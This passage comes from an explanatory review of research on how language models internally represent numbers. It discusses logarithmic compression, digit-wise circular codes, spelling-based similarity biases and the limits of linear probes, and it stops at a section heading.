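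A high R² on these addition problems is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe could reach 0.99 by reading only how many digits a number has. That probe's best estimate for every four-digit number would be about 4,750, whether the number was 1,100 or 9,800. But the numbers run from two to ten digits, so nearly all the variation in their logarithms is between numbers of different lengths.

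In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) describe a control for number length. They gave each problem an extra random number, with as many digits as the real ones, and fitted a probe to predict it. Such a probe can use only length. Probes for the real numbers had consistently smaller errors, so they were using more than length. In LLaMA-2-7B, predictions for numbers of the same length bunched together after the first layer but followed the true values closely by layer 10.

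### What a linear probe makes of a logarithm

Suppose that a hidden state holds only the natural logarithm of a number, and a researcher fits a linear probe to the number itself. The fit is far from perfect, but it is good enough to mislead. Let the numbers x be spread evenly between 0 and N, and let z = ln x. Then

Var(x) = N²/12, Var(z) = 1, Cov(x, z) = N/4

and the R² of the best straight-line fit is

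R² = Cov(x, z)² / (Var(x) · Var(z)) = (N²/16) / (N²/12) = 0.75

The upper limit N cancels, so the result is the same for numbers up to 100 or up to a million. With N = 1,000, the fitted probe is

prediction = 750 + 250 · ln(x / 1,000)

Noise in a state with evenly spaced numbers could also produce an R² of 0.75. The predictions would then shrink towards the mean of 500, as the previous section described, which looks quite different from the error caused by logarithmic spacing.

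| True value | Reading from a logarithmic state | Average reading from a noisy, evenly spaced state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −401 | 133 |
| 100 | 174 | 200 |
| 250 | 403 | 313 |
| 500 | 577 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 875 |

Noise makes the probe read small numbers too high and large ones too low. A logarithmic state makes it read too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle, from about 64 to about 637. The probe reads 10 as −401 and 1,000 as 750 because it fits a straight line to a curve. The first reading is clearly not what the model represents, but the second is plausible enough that a researcher could take it for evidence that the model underestimates large values.

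The pattern is hard to detect over a narrow range. Between 500 and 1,000, the logarithm is nearly straight, and the same kind of probe reaches an R² of 0.99. AlQuabeh and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of linear encoding came from ranges too narrow to show the curve.

A linear probe can also fit raw numbers well over a wide range, because a hidden state has many entries and the probe can combine them. With the logarithm alone, R² is 0.75. Adding an entry that holds the square of the logarithm raises it to 0.94, and adding the cube as well raises it to 0.98. No one has shown that language models store these quantities, but almost any entries that curve in different ways would help. A good linear fit to raw numbers therefore does not rule out logarithmic spacing along the main direction.

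### Measuring distances instead of fitting a probe

Cacioli avoided choosing a direction by comparing distances between whole hidden states. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five carrier sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity". For each number and layer, Cacioli averaged the five hidden states and then measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs of numbers. Two formulas competed to explain the distances:

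linear: distance = a + b · |m − n|

logarithmic: distance = a + b · |ln m − ln n|

The linear and logarithmic formulas give opposite rankings for some pairs of distances. Under the linear formula, 300 and 1,000 should lie much further apart than 1 and 9, because they differ by 700 rather than 8. Under the logarithmic formula, 1 and 9 should lie further apart, because 9 is nine times 1 while 1,000 is only a little over three times 300.

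In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in the distances (R²), compared with 14 to 32 percent for the linear formula. Cacioli also ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart and compared this ranking with each formula's predicted ranking, a method that neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. The rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic formula and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The 325 distances are not independent, because each number belongs to 25 pairs, so Cacioli tested the correlations by shuffling the 26 numbers 10,000 times and recomputing them each time.

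The logarithmic formula also fit better than the linear one in Mistral-7B-Instruct, and in both models for durations (1 second to 1 year) and distances (1 metre to 1,000 kilometres). These results held at all 16 layers in the second half of each network. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, showed the same pattern more weakly, with an R² of up to 0.54 in its middle layers.

A third formula replaces the logarithms with powers, |m^β − n^β|. The exponent β is named after the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who described the strength of a sensation as a power of the stimulus. An exponent of 1 gives even spacing, and the spacing becomes logarithmic as the exponent approaches 0. Cacioli obtained an exponent of about 0.01 for numbers, compared with Stevens' exponent of about 0.33 for brightness, and concludes that the models compress numbers more strongly than any human sense compresses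 its stimuli. That comparison is shaky because Stevens derived his exponents from people's ratings of what they felt, whereas Cacioli's describes distances between hidden states.

Several controls support the idea that the pattern is related to size. The logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances, while the number of digits explained only 8 to 15 percent. Cacioli also chose 26 nouns that match the numbers in frequency, and the distances between them had no such gradient. Cacioli concedes that any smooth compression would give similar rank correlations, so the results do not show that the spacing is specifically logarithmic.

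These sentences were simple and almost identical, and numbers in ordinary text look less orderly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) took numbers from web pages, grouped them by order of magnitude and averaged the hidden states in each group. In two Gemma models and one Qwen model, they needed four or five directions to capture 90 percent of the variation between the averages, and the numbers did not line up in order along the main directions. Linear probes for the order of magnitude had an R² above 0.93 on their training data but only 0.54 to 0.69 on new examples. A model may well have a compressed number line for short sentences about numbers and a less orderly representation for prices, dates and page numbers, though Bassi and Tomar did not separate these kinds of numbers.

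### Weber's law and the models' answers

In 1834 the physiologist Ernst Weber described a regularity in human perception that now bears his name. The smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed share of the quantity:

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 12 from 10, or 120 from 100. Logarithmic spacing with equal noise at every magnitude produces Weber's law, because 10 and 12 are as far apart on a logarithmic scale as 100 and 120. Human Weber fractions for numbers usually fall between 0.10 and 0.25.

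Cacioli tested whether the models follow Weber's law with comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", which they cannot settle by comparing digits. Llama chose correctly in 78.5 percent of cases and Mistral in 74.8 percent. Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the two numbers, and Cacioli estimated its Weber fraction at 0.20. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference, and its estimated Weber fraction was 0.53, outside the human range. Since both models have logarithmic spacing, the spacing alone cannot explain why only Llama behaves as the law predicts.

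Even Llama's threshold of 0.20 is weaker evidence of a match with human perception than it appears, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Accuracy also rose only from 75 percent when the larger number was 5 percent bigger to 89 percent when it was three times as big. If the only source of error were constant noise on a logarithmic scale, a reader with a threshold of 20 percent would be right about 57 percent of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. Cacioli corrected the threshold for the model's preference for one answer position, so the predicted and observed figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a model that misjudges 36 against 12 in one case out of ten is probably making some other kind of mistake, perhaps in converting "three dozen" to 36.

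Both models scored between 47 and 50 percent on durations and distances, which is chance. Cacioli treats this as evidence that a model can have logarithmic spacing for a quantity without being able to compare its values. However, the questions mixed units, as in "1 year" against "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting units. Before collecting data, Cacioli registered a plan to replace the mixed-unit version with one that had all durations in seconds and all distances in metres if hidden states for equal quantities in different units turned out to be dissimilar. They were dissimilar, but Cacioli did not run the replacement, reasoning that the models were at chance anyway. The argument needs this single-unit test because unit conversion is one of the most likely reasons the models scored at chance.

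### Does the model use the compressed direction?

In the patching experiment described in the first section, Cacioli shifted Llama's hidden states along the direction that orders the numbers. These shifts affected the answers 4.07 times as much as random shifts did at layer 5, and 1.22 times as much at layer 23. Cacioli calls this ratio specificity, and infers that the model compares numbers in its early layers and does not use the orderly arrangement of numbers in its later ones.

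This evidence is weak, partly because the direction comes from the degenerate probe with 26 values. Mistral also fits this explanation less well, with a specificity of 2.85 at an early layer and 2.29 at the layer with the strongest pattern. The paper reports the effect at layer 23 in Llama inconsistently, as a change in probability of 0.001 in its table and 0.011 in its text. The effect at layer 5 was 0.028, so the effect at layer 23 is either negligible or more than a third as large.

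A second inconsistency concerns Mistral's ability to compare plain numerals, as in "Which is larger, 47 or 83?" Its accuracy is 50.0 percent in one table but 99.4 percent in the account of the patching experiment. Cacioli concludes from the first figure that Mistral represents the number line but cannot use it to compare numbers. The prompts may have differed, but if the second figure reflects what Mistral can do, it has no such general inability. A reviewer would normally raise these problems, but the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cacioli has published the data and code, so another group could easily check the distance measurements, which do not depend on either of the disputed figures.

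Patching experiments by Zhu and colleagues independently support a difference between early and late layers. They replaced hidden states in Mistral-7B with states from a problem in which the first number was 9,999. Before layer 14, replacing the states of the number's own tokens changed the answer greatly. After layer 20, it had almost no effect, and only the last token of the prompt mattered. A probe could also read the number from other tokens after the number, but replacing their states had almost no effect at any layer. Llama may also have moved the information it uses for the answer to the end of the prompt by layer 23. If so, the orderly arrangement that remains at the number's own tokens no longer affects the answer.

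Zhu and colleagues also shifted the last token's hidden state along their probe's direction for larger answers. Across layers 14 to 19, this made the model give a larger answer in 73 percent of cases, far more often than when they only lengthened the hidden state as a comparison.

### Why compression might arise

The usual explanation for logarithmic spacing is efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely than rare ones. In a simple version, each value gets room in proportion to how often it occurs. If the frequency of a number x falls as 1/x, the room between two numbers m and n is

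∫ (1/x) dx from m to n = ln n − ln m

which is logarithmic spacing.

Small numbers are far more common in text. Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found that frequency falls roughly as x^−0.77. A number ten times as large is therefore about six times as rare, whereas under 1/x it would be ten times as rare. If spacing is proportional to the measured frequencies, positions are proportional to x^0.23, and each tenfold step takes up about 1.7 times as much room as the one before. This is strong compression but not a pure logarithm, since the factor would be 10 for even spacing and 1 for a logarithm. The exponent of 0.01 that Cacioli measured is closer to a logarithm than the theory predicts from these frequencies. Cacioli considers the difference unimportant, since any frequency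 exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 should give approximately logarithmic spacing.

Experiments in people support the theory. People distinguish nearby numbers of items less precisely as the numbers grow. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* calls this finding well known and tests it against several models of efficient coding. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) varied the range from which they drew the numbers. People's imprecision grew as the range widened, but less than proportionally, and by a different amount when they estimated numbers than when they compared them. This fits a system that puts more effort into precision where the task rewards it, whereas a fixed logarithmic scale in the brain would not predict it.

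Greater precision does not require a language model to use more energy or neurons, so its lower precision for large numbers needs another explanation. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer one in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*. They show mathematically that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, favours representations that are more sensitive to common features, even when nothing limits the network's capacity. They also found this pattern in networks trained to recognise objects. The evidence for numbers in language models is only a correlation between frequency and spacing. Testing whether frequency causes the compression would require training a model on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones and seeing whether the compression disappears.

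A follow-up paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), seems to count against the parallel with biology. Cacioli measured how much the hidden states for one number vary across the five carrier sentences. In animals, the error of an estimate grows in proportion to the number, so the benchmark was proportional growth in this scatter, an exponent of 1. One preregistered hypothesis was that the models would fall below the benchmark because they lack the metabolic limits of a brain. Along the main direction, the exponent was −0.19 in Llama and −0.21 in Mistral, which means the scatter shrank slightly as the numbers grew.

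However, an exponent of 1 seems the wrong standard for a logarithmic line. Constant scatter on such a line means an error proportional to the number, so the exponent that matches Weber's law is 0. With an exponent of −0.19, scatter equal to 10 percent of the number at 10 falls to about 6.5 percent at 100, so the absolute error still grows from 1 to about 6.5. The models are somewhat more precise about large numbers than Weber's law predicts, but far from the opposite of it. Five sentences is also a small sample, and scatter across wordings reflects context as well as noise. When Cacioli removed the average effect of each sentence, the exponent for the whole hidden state was within 0.01 of zero.

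### Spacing and value

The slide rule in the first section has logarithmic spacing, which crowds its large numbers together, but anyone who knows the scale can still read correct values from it. Compressed spacing in a language model leads to wrong values only if something in the model treats equal distances along the line as equal amounts.

If a later layer treated logarithmic spacing as linear, the errors would be large and easy to recognise. It would give 100 as the midpoint of 10 and 1,000, when the correct answer is 505. It would also place 100 two thirds of the way along a line from 1 to 1,000, instead of a tenth. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite experiments in which young children, and adults with little schooling, made this second error when asked to place numbers on a line. Those experiments measure people's judgements of a number's value, whereas the experiments on language models measure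 only the distances between hidden states.

Steering could give similar evidence if a researcher pushed the hidden state by the same amount along one direction in many addition problems. The push should multiply every answer by about the same factor if the later layers use that direction as a logarithmic scale, and add about the same amount if they use it as a linear one. Zhu and colleagues checked only whether the answer became larger. In the one successful case they print, the push changed the answer from 6,455 to 12,515, which doubling and adding 6,000 would explain about equally well.

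Language models' accuracy at arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that they take large numbers for smaller ones. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that Llama 3 8B gets 0.24 percent of sums wrong when both numbers are below 500, and 0.01 percent of subtractions with numbers below 1,000. Cacioli found strong compression in a model of the same family and size. If that model took 900 for 800 and 300 for 290, it would regularly get 900 − 300 wrong. But the model might subtract digit by digit without using the compressed direction. Its accuracy would then not show what that direction represents, and the compression would not affect these answers.

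Despite the compression, a model can still represent the difference between neighbouring large numbers. The sine-wave probe in the same paper identifies the exact integer from 0 to 999 with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models, on numbers that the probe never saw in training. It reads the vectors that enter the first layer, so later layers could still lose the exact value. But at least at the start, the number line that AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli describe is only part of how the model represents numbers, and other parts can separate 990 from 1,000.

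Language models sometimes favour small digits in their answers. *Benford's Curse (2025)* tested six open models on seven kinds of numerical task in which each digit from 0 to 9 is correct equally often. In a simpler task, finding the last term of a sequence, the model was noticeably more accurate when the final digit was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9. This is an error in the model's output, measured against known correct answers, and it concerns single digits. Replacing 9 with 1 in the last place of 729 changes the number by about 1 percent, while the same replacement in the first place of 929 changes it by 86 percent. A compressed number line would make the first mistake much more likely than the second, but a tendency to write small digits could produce either.

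## Number codes that mix size with spelling

Compression changes the spacing of numbers along a line but keeps their order. Language models also show a distortion that no spacing could produce. A model that compared numbers partly by their digits might treat 785 as closer to 685, which shares two digits with it, than to 791, which shares only one. For the same reason, it would treat 691 as closer to 791 than to 685. On a line that runs in order through 685, 691, 785 and 791, the first comparison requires the distance from 785 to 791 to be greater than the distance from 685 to 785. The second requires the distance from 691 to 791 to be less than the distance from 685 to 691. These can't both be true, because the stretch from 785 to 791 lies within the stretch from 691 to 791, and the stretch from 685 to 691 lies within the stretch from 685 to 785.

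### Similarity ratings for every pair up to 999

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1. They collected ratings for all pairs of integers from 0 to 999, in both orders, and tried to predict them from two distances.

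One was edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. The other depends only on the ratio between the numbers:

numerical distance = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|) = 1 − (smaller number / larger number)

Each number first has 0.0001 added to it, because zero has no logarithm. For 785 and 685, the edit distance is 1, because only the 7 has to change, and the numerical distance is 1 − 685/785, or 0.127. Dividing each distance by its largest value in the range, which is 3 for edit distance and almost exactly 1 for numerical distance, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity. For 785 and 685, the similarity is 0.67 by spelling and 0.87 by size. For 785 and 791, it is 0.33 by spelling and 0.99 by size, so 685 is closer to 785 by spelling but 791 is closer by size.

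Marjieh and colleagues then fitted the ratings with a weighted sum of the two similarities. They repeated this with the numbers written as int(785), which marks a whole number in code, and as str(785), which marks a string of characters. The table gives the average R² over the six models.

| Prompt | Size alone | Spelling alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Marked as whole numbers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
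| Marked as strings | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Adding spelling to size as a predictor raised R² by 0.12 for plain numbers, by less than 0.08 for numbers marked as whole numbers, and by 0.21 for strings. Spelling mattered more in unfamiliar notation. For ordinary numerals, size alone explained 78 percent of the variation in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings, and spelling alone explained 11 percent. When the same numbers appeared in base 4, where 785 is written 30101, size alone explained 34 percent and spelling alone 37 percent.

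A rating that depends on spelling isn't necessarily wrong, because "similar" can refer to digits as well as size. A person might reasonably call 785 and 685 similar because both end in 85. This ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since some of the effect remained under int(), and GPT-4o's ratings still showed traces of spelling when the prompt asked about closeness instead of similarity.

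Embedding models, which turn each text into one vector so that software can compare texts by distance, show a similar pattern with physical measurements. Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 of them in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Across all 24, when one of two measurements was closer in size to a third, the models ranked it as more similar only 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

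### Probing for the distance between two numbers

Ratings come from the model's output, so Marjieh and colleagues also probed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating, and fitted two linear probes on 9,500 pairs of numbers. One probe predicted the edit distance between the two numbers, and the other predicted their numerical distance. On 250,000 pairs of numbers up to 500, the numerical-distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and at 0.39 with edit distance.

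Some of that 0.39 is unavoidable, because numbers of similar size often share digits. The two distances correlate at 0.27. If the numerical probe's errors were unrelated to spelling, its predictions would correlate with edit distance at about 0.92 × 0.27, or 0.25. The actual 0.39 is clearly higher, so the errors correlate positively with edit distance.

This is the closest that Marjieh and colleagues come to showing a biased internal representation, but there are two other explanations. First, the probe may have picked up edit distance, which is correlated with numerical distance and available in the same hidden state. Second, it may have picked up the planned rating instead of an earlier estimate of the distance. The hidden state comes from layer 25 of 32, just before the model gives its rating, so it very likely already contains that rating, and the ratings themselves mix size and spelling.

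### Choosing the wrong test tube

Marjieh and colleagues tested whether spelling leads to mistakes by asking models questions with a correct answer. In one example, they told the models that they needed a compound at a concentration of 785 parts per million and had two test tubes, one at 685 and one at 791. The models had to name the tube with the most similar concentration and say nothing else. In every question, the wrong option differed from the target by one digit, while the right option was closer in size but shared only the first digit.

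The error rate varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37 percent of the three-digit questions and 47 percent of the five-digit ones. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11 and 19 percent, and GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, in only 0.02 and 0.41 percent.

Marjieh and colleagues count every wrong choice as a sign of string bias, which overstates that bias in the smallest model. The wrong option was always the one with the similar spelling, so a model that guessed would score 50 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B comes close to that on five-digit numbers. A fairer test would add questions in which both options share the same number of digits with the target. Another would replace 685 with 285, which also differs from 785 by one digit but is off by 500 instead of 100. A model misled by spelling should keep making the mistake, whereas one that is merely poor at comparing sizes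 should make it much less often.

### A circle for each digit

A model that represents numbers digit by digit would tend to confuse 785 with 685 even if it didn't compare their spellings. Levy and Geva (2025) propose this kind of representation in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They started from the errors that Llama 3 8B makes in long sums. For example, the correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Across 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. A model that added approximate sizes should instead produce wrong answers close to the correct one.

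Comparisons between two numbers also suggest that Llama relies on digits rather than overall size. Levy and Geva used pairs that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. Llama was correct for 94 percent of the pairs that differ in the units, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. If it compared sizes, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be by far the easiest. Cacioli found that Llama's accuracy depends on the ratio between two numbers, but only tested this with comparisons that can't be made from the digits alone.

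Levy and Geva then trained circular probes. They placed the ten digits evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that a digit d has the coordinates

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

A separate linear probe for each digit place predicts these two coordinates from the hidden state, and the angle of the resulting point gives the digit. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the remaining 200, in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit for 91 percent of numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. When Levy and Geva expressed the numbers in other bases, accuracy was at most 16 percent, except in base 5, where it was 67 percent in Llama and 72 percent in Mistral. A probe that placed whole numbers around one large circle was right less than 1 percent of the time.

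On such circles, 785 is closer to 685 than to 791. Neighbouring digits on a circle of radius 1 are 0.62 apart, so 785 and 685, which differ only in the hundreds digit (7 and 6), are also 0.62 apart. Between 785 and 791, the tens digits 8 and 9 are 0.62 apart and the units digits 5 and 1 are 1.90 apart, for a combined distance of √(0.62² + 1.90²), or 2.0. This assumes that all three circles are the same size, which no one has established. Cacioli's finding that the number of digits explains less of the spacing than the logarithm is not evidence against this ordering, because 685, 785 and 791 all have three digits.

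Digit circles and edit distance make different predictions in other cases. On a circle, 9 is next to 0 and far from 4, while edit distance counts any digit replacement as one edit. 78 is also one edit from 785, but the two differ in every place when their units digits are aligned. The circles also seem to encode more than the written characters. Levy and Geva tested their Llama probes on the words "zero" to "fifty", which contain no numerals, and the probes were right 69 percent of the time at the best layer.

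To check whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds or subtracts 5. Moving the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent for a shift along a linear probe's direction. In about half the cases the answer was close, for instance with the digit off by one. The circles are probably only part of what the model uses, because these rates are low and the researchers had to amplify the shifted part of the hidden state 19 times to reach them.

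*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found stronger effects later in the calculation. The researchers looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the digits in one particular place, and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity during another sum. When the units neurons are given their activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the model answers 347 + 231 with 573 instead of 578. The swap produced exactly the intended change in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 69 percent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 15 to 34 percent. The sums in these tests involved no carrying, so the columns didn't affect one another.

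A mistake in carrying could also produce the errors that Levy and Geva found, which they suggest look as if the model had misread a digit in the input. In the sum where the model answered 823 instead of 833, the units add up to 23, so carrying 1 instead of 2 gives the same wrong answer even when every digit is read correctly. Errors of exactly 10 or 100 therefore support the idea that the model calculates in separate digits, but they don't show that it represented any of the inputs wrongly.

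### Probes built from waves

A circle of digits is a special case of a wave. As a number rises from 0 to 999, its position on the units circle repeats every 10 steps, just as a sine wave with a period of 10 does. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* uses many such waves at once. For every integer n from 0 to 999, its probe calculates a score

score(n) = (A · h) · (B · s(n))

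where h is the number's embedding, s(n) lists the heights of sine and cosine waves at n, and A and B are weights that the probe learns. The integer with the highest score is the reading. Since s(n) exists for every integer, the probe can recognise numbers that were missing from its training data. In control tests it failed completely on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so it wasn't memorising.

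The sine-wave probe is almost always exact in most of the models, whereas Zhu and colleagues' linear probe usually missed by more than 1 percent, which for 785 means a reading below about 777 or above about 793. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from embeddings to hidden states, using numbers in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Sine-wave probes were more than 90 percent accurate in most cases across six models and all their layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on formulas, but those trained on formulas did badly on ordinary text.

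Not every model fits the pattern. The sine-wave probe does poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings look irregular, even though that model gets only 0.05 percent of additions wrong. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues swapped parts of the hidden state just before the answer to an arithmetic problem. The directions that best fit the waves accounted for 84 percent of the effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 percent in Gemma4-12B, a newer model that also takes images as input. Most of the detailed evidence for circles comes from Llama 3, so it may describe that family better than language models in general. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that wave probes trained on addition can also steer Llama's answers to questions about cyclic concepts.

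A wave in the embeddings doesn't prove that a model stores digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave with a period of 10, but a linear classifier identified the last digit from its embeddings no better than chance. With the transformer's embeddings, the classifier closed 85 percent of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit were too scattered for the classifier to separate them from the rest.

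### A straight line fitted to a circle

Suppose that a hidden state stores a digit d perfectly, as a point on a circle, and nothing else. A researcher who doesn't know this fits a linear probe to the digit's value. If all ten digits are equally common, least squares gives

prediction = 4.5 − cos(36° · d) − 3.08 · sin(36° · d)

with an R² of 0.63. The readings look like this:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
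|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The linear probe reads 0 as 3.5 and 9 as 5.5. It gives the same value for 0 and 4, and for 1 and 3. When a network encodes three-digit numbers with one circle per digit, the same kind of probe reads 700 as about 812 and 900 as about 589. The whole error comes from the linear probe, because a circular probe reads every digit exactly. A researcher who used only the linear probe could easily conclude that the network badly underestimates numbers in the nine hundreds.

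Real hidden states also contain a rough size, which keeps a linear probe from failing this badly. A trace of the same error may remain, appearing as residuals that repeat every ten or every hundred. Circular probes place the digits around a circle, where 0 and 9 are neighbours, so noise of slightly more than 18 degrees can turn a leading 0 into a 9 and make 085 read as 985. A wrong digit from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has the digit wrong.

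Štefánik and colleagues fitted their sine-wave probe to the days of the week and the months, and its only errors were on Monday and January, the first items. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. The models hadn't changed, so the researchers suspect that the probe itself fails at zero, the number assigned to the first item. They also compared sine-wave probes with TunedLens, a general tool that translates a middle layer's hidden state into the model's likely output words. With TunedLens, the last token's state in long numbers split into several tokens appeared to hold little about the earlier parts, but a sine-wave probe recovered the part just before it with 99 percent accuracy.

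The same caution applies to the linear probe that Opitz and Michail fitted to embedding models. It learned to weight the differences between two vectors, which raised the average rank correlation with physical distance only from 0.33 to 0.36. They conclude that the problem isn't just a poorly calibrated similarity score. They may be right, but a probe of this form could also miss sizes that the embeddings store digit by digit.

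The direction and scale of a number code can also change between contexts. Juan and colleagues gave Gemma the same arithmetic problems as text and as images, and kept only the problems it answered correctly in both forms. The shift in the hidden state from one answer to another was about 0.65 times as large for images as for text, and pointed in a different direction. A linear probe trained on text and then frozen would probably give wrong readings for the images, even though the model answered every problem correctly.

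### What remains with a well-matched probe

The sine-wave probe for Llama 3 1B misread four embeddings, those of 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted these embeddings until the probe read them correctly, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent, but on multiplications it fell only from 8.5 to 7.7 percent. The model's arithmetic therefore depends at least partly on what the probe detects. Of the four numbers, only 4 could be an operand in the paper's main addition test, and it would appear in about 0.4 percent of the problems. Problems with misread operands accounted for 4.6 percent of the errors there. In subtraction they accounted for 0.4 percent, slightly less than their share of the problems. The four embeddings are good candidates for real faults, but they are isolated and follow no rule that would make them a systematic bias.

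The spelling effect is different because it concerns the relation between two numbers. Well-matched probes recover 785 as exactly 785 in most models and layers, so they give no evidence that the model blurs it with 685. But if the hidden state has a circle for each digit, the states for 785 and 685 are still close because they have the same position on two of the three circles, and a better probe doesn't change that. As with compression, this closeness is harmless unless later layers treat it as closeness in size. Llama 3.1 8B's choices of test tube are what we would expect if later layers did this, though guessing could explain many of them.

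The numerical-distance probe's tendency to reflect spelling is a second, weaker candidate, since Marjieh and colleagues tried only a linear probe and applied it just before the answer. A researcher could examine the test-tube errors more directly by applying digit probes to the three concentrations in the questions Llama gets wrong. If the probes read 785, 685 and 791 correctly, the model probably represented them accurately and made its mistake in comparing them. If they read 791 as 191, the error would be in how the model represented that number, provided that the same probes read it correctly in the questions Llama gets right.

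## When a probe and the model's answer disagree

If a model answers that 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580, it may have represented one of the numbers wrongly, or it may have represented both correctly and still chosen the wrong one. To tell these apart, Yuchi and colleagues tested whether the hidden states encode which number is larger. They had already trained probes for the size of each number, as described in the first section. They also fitted a linear classifier to the hidden state at the last token of the question, when the model has read both numbers. A positive result from this comparison probe means the first number is larger.

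| Model | Model's answers, % correct | Comparison probe, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 |

GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first, got 94.19 percent of the questions right, but outside researchers can't read its hidden states. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

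### How large a bias would have to be

The table suggests that most of the wrong answers arise after the model has represented the numbers. The probes alone can't prove this, because a probe fitted to the correct rankings would learn to offset a constant bias in how the model represents one notation. But such a bias would have to be enormous to explain the wrong answers.

Suppose a model compares numbers perfectly but represents numbers in scientific notation as too large by some factor. It then goes wrong only when the number in ordinary digits is larger by less than that factor. If both numbers have the same length and are otherwise random, a 20 percent bias makes about 10 percent of the answers wrong. To get 30 percent wrong, as Qwen3-8B did, the model would have to represent 5.7 × 10² as about 1,140. To get half wrong, it would have to choose the number in scientific notation every time.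 Yuchi and colleagues note that language models can correctly answer "What is 5.7 × 10²?", which would be surprising if they represented it as 1,140.

Mistral and Llama-2 almost always gave whichever number came second in the question. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the prompt's one solved example, Llama-2 switched to always giving the first. (Their appendix describes the original example's answer as coming second, while the printed prompt has it first, but the switch is informative either way.) The numbers to be compared stayed the same, so misrepresenting their size can't explain the change. With five examples whose answers alternated between the two positions, the position preference disappeared in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2, and all the models improved. The small models still guessed when the numbers were within about 7 percent of each other.

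There could still be a smaller bias towards one notation. It would cause more errors when the larger number is in the other notation, mostly when the two numbers are close. Yuchi and colleagues sorted the errors by ratio, length and position in the question, but not by which notation the larger number was in.

### Did the model or the probe compare the numbers?

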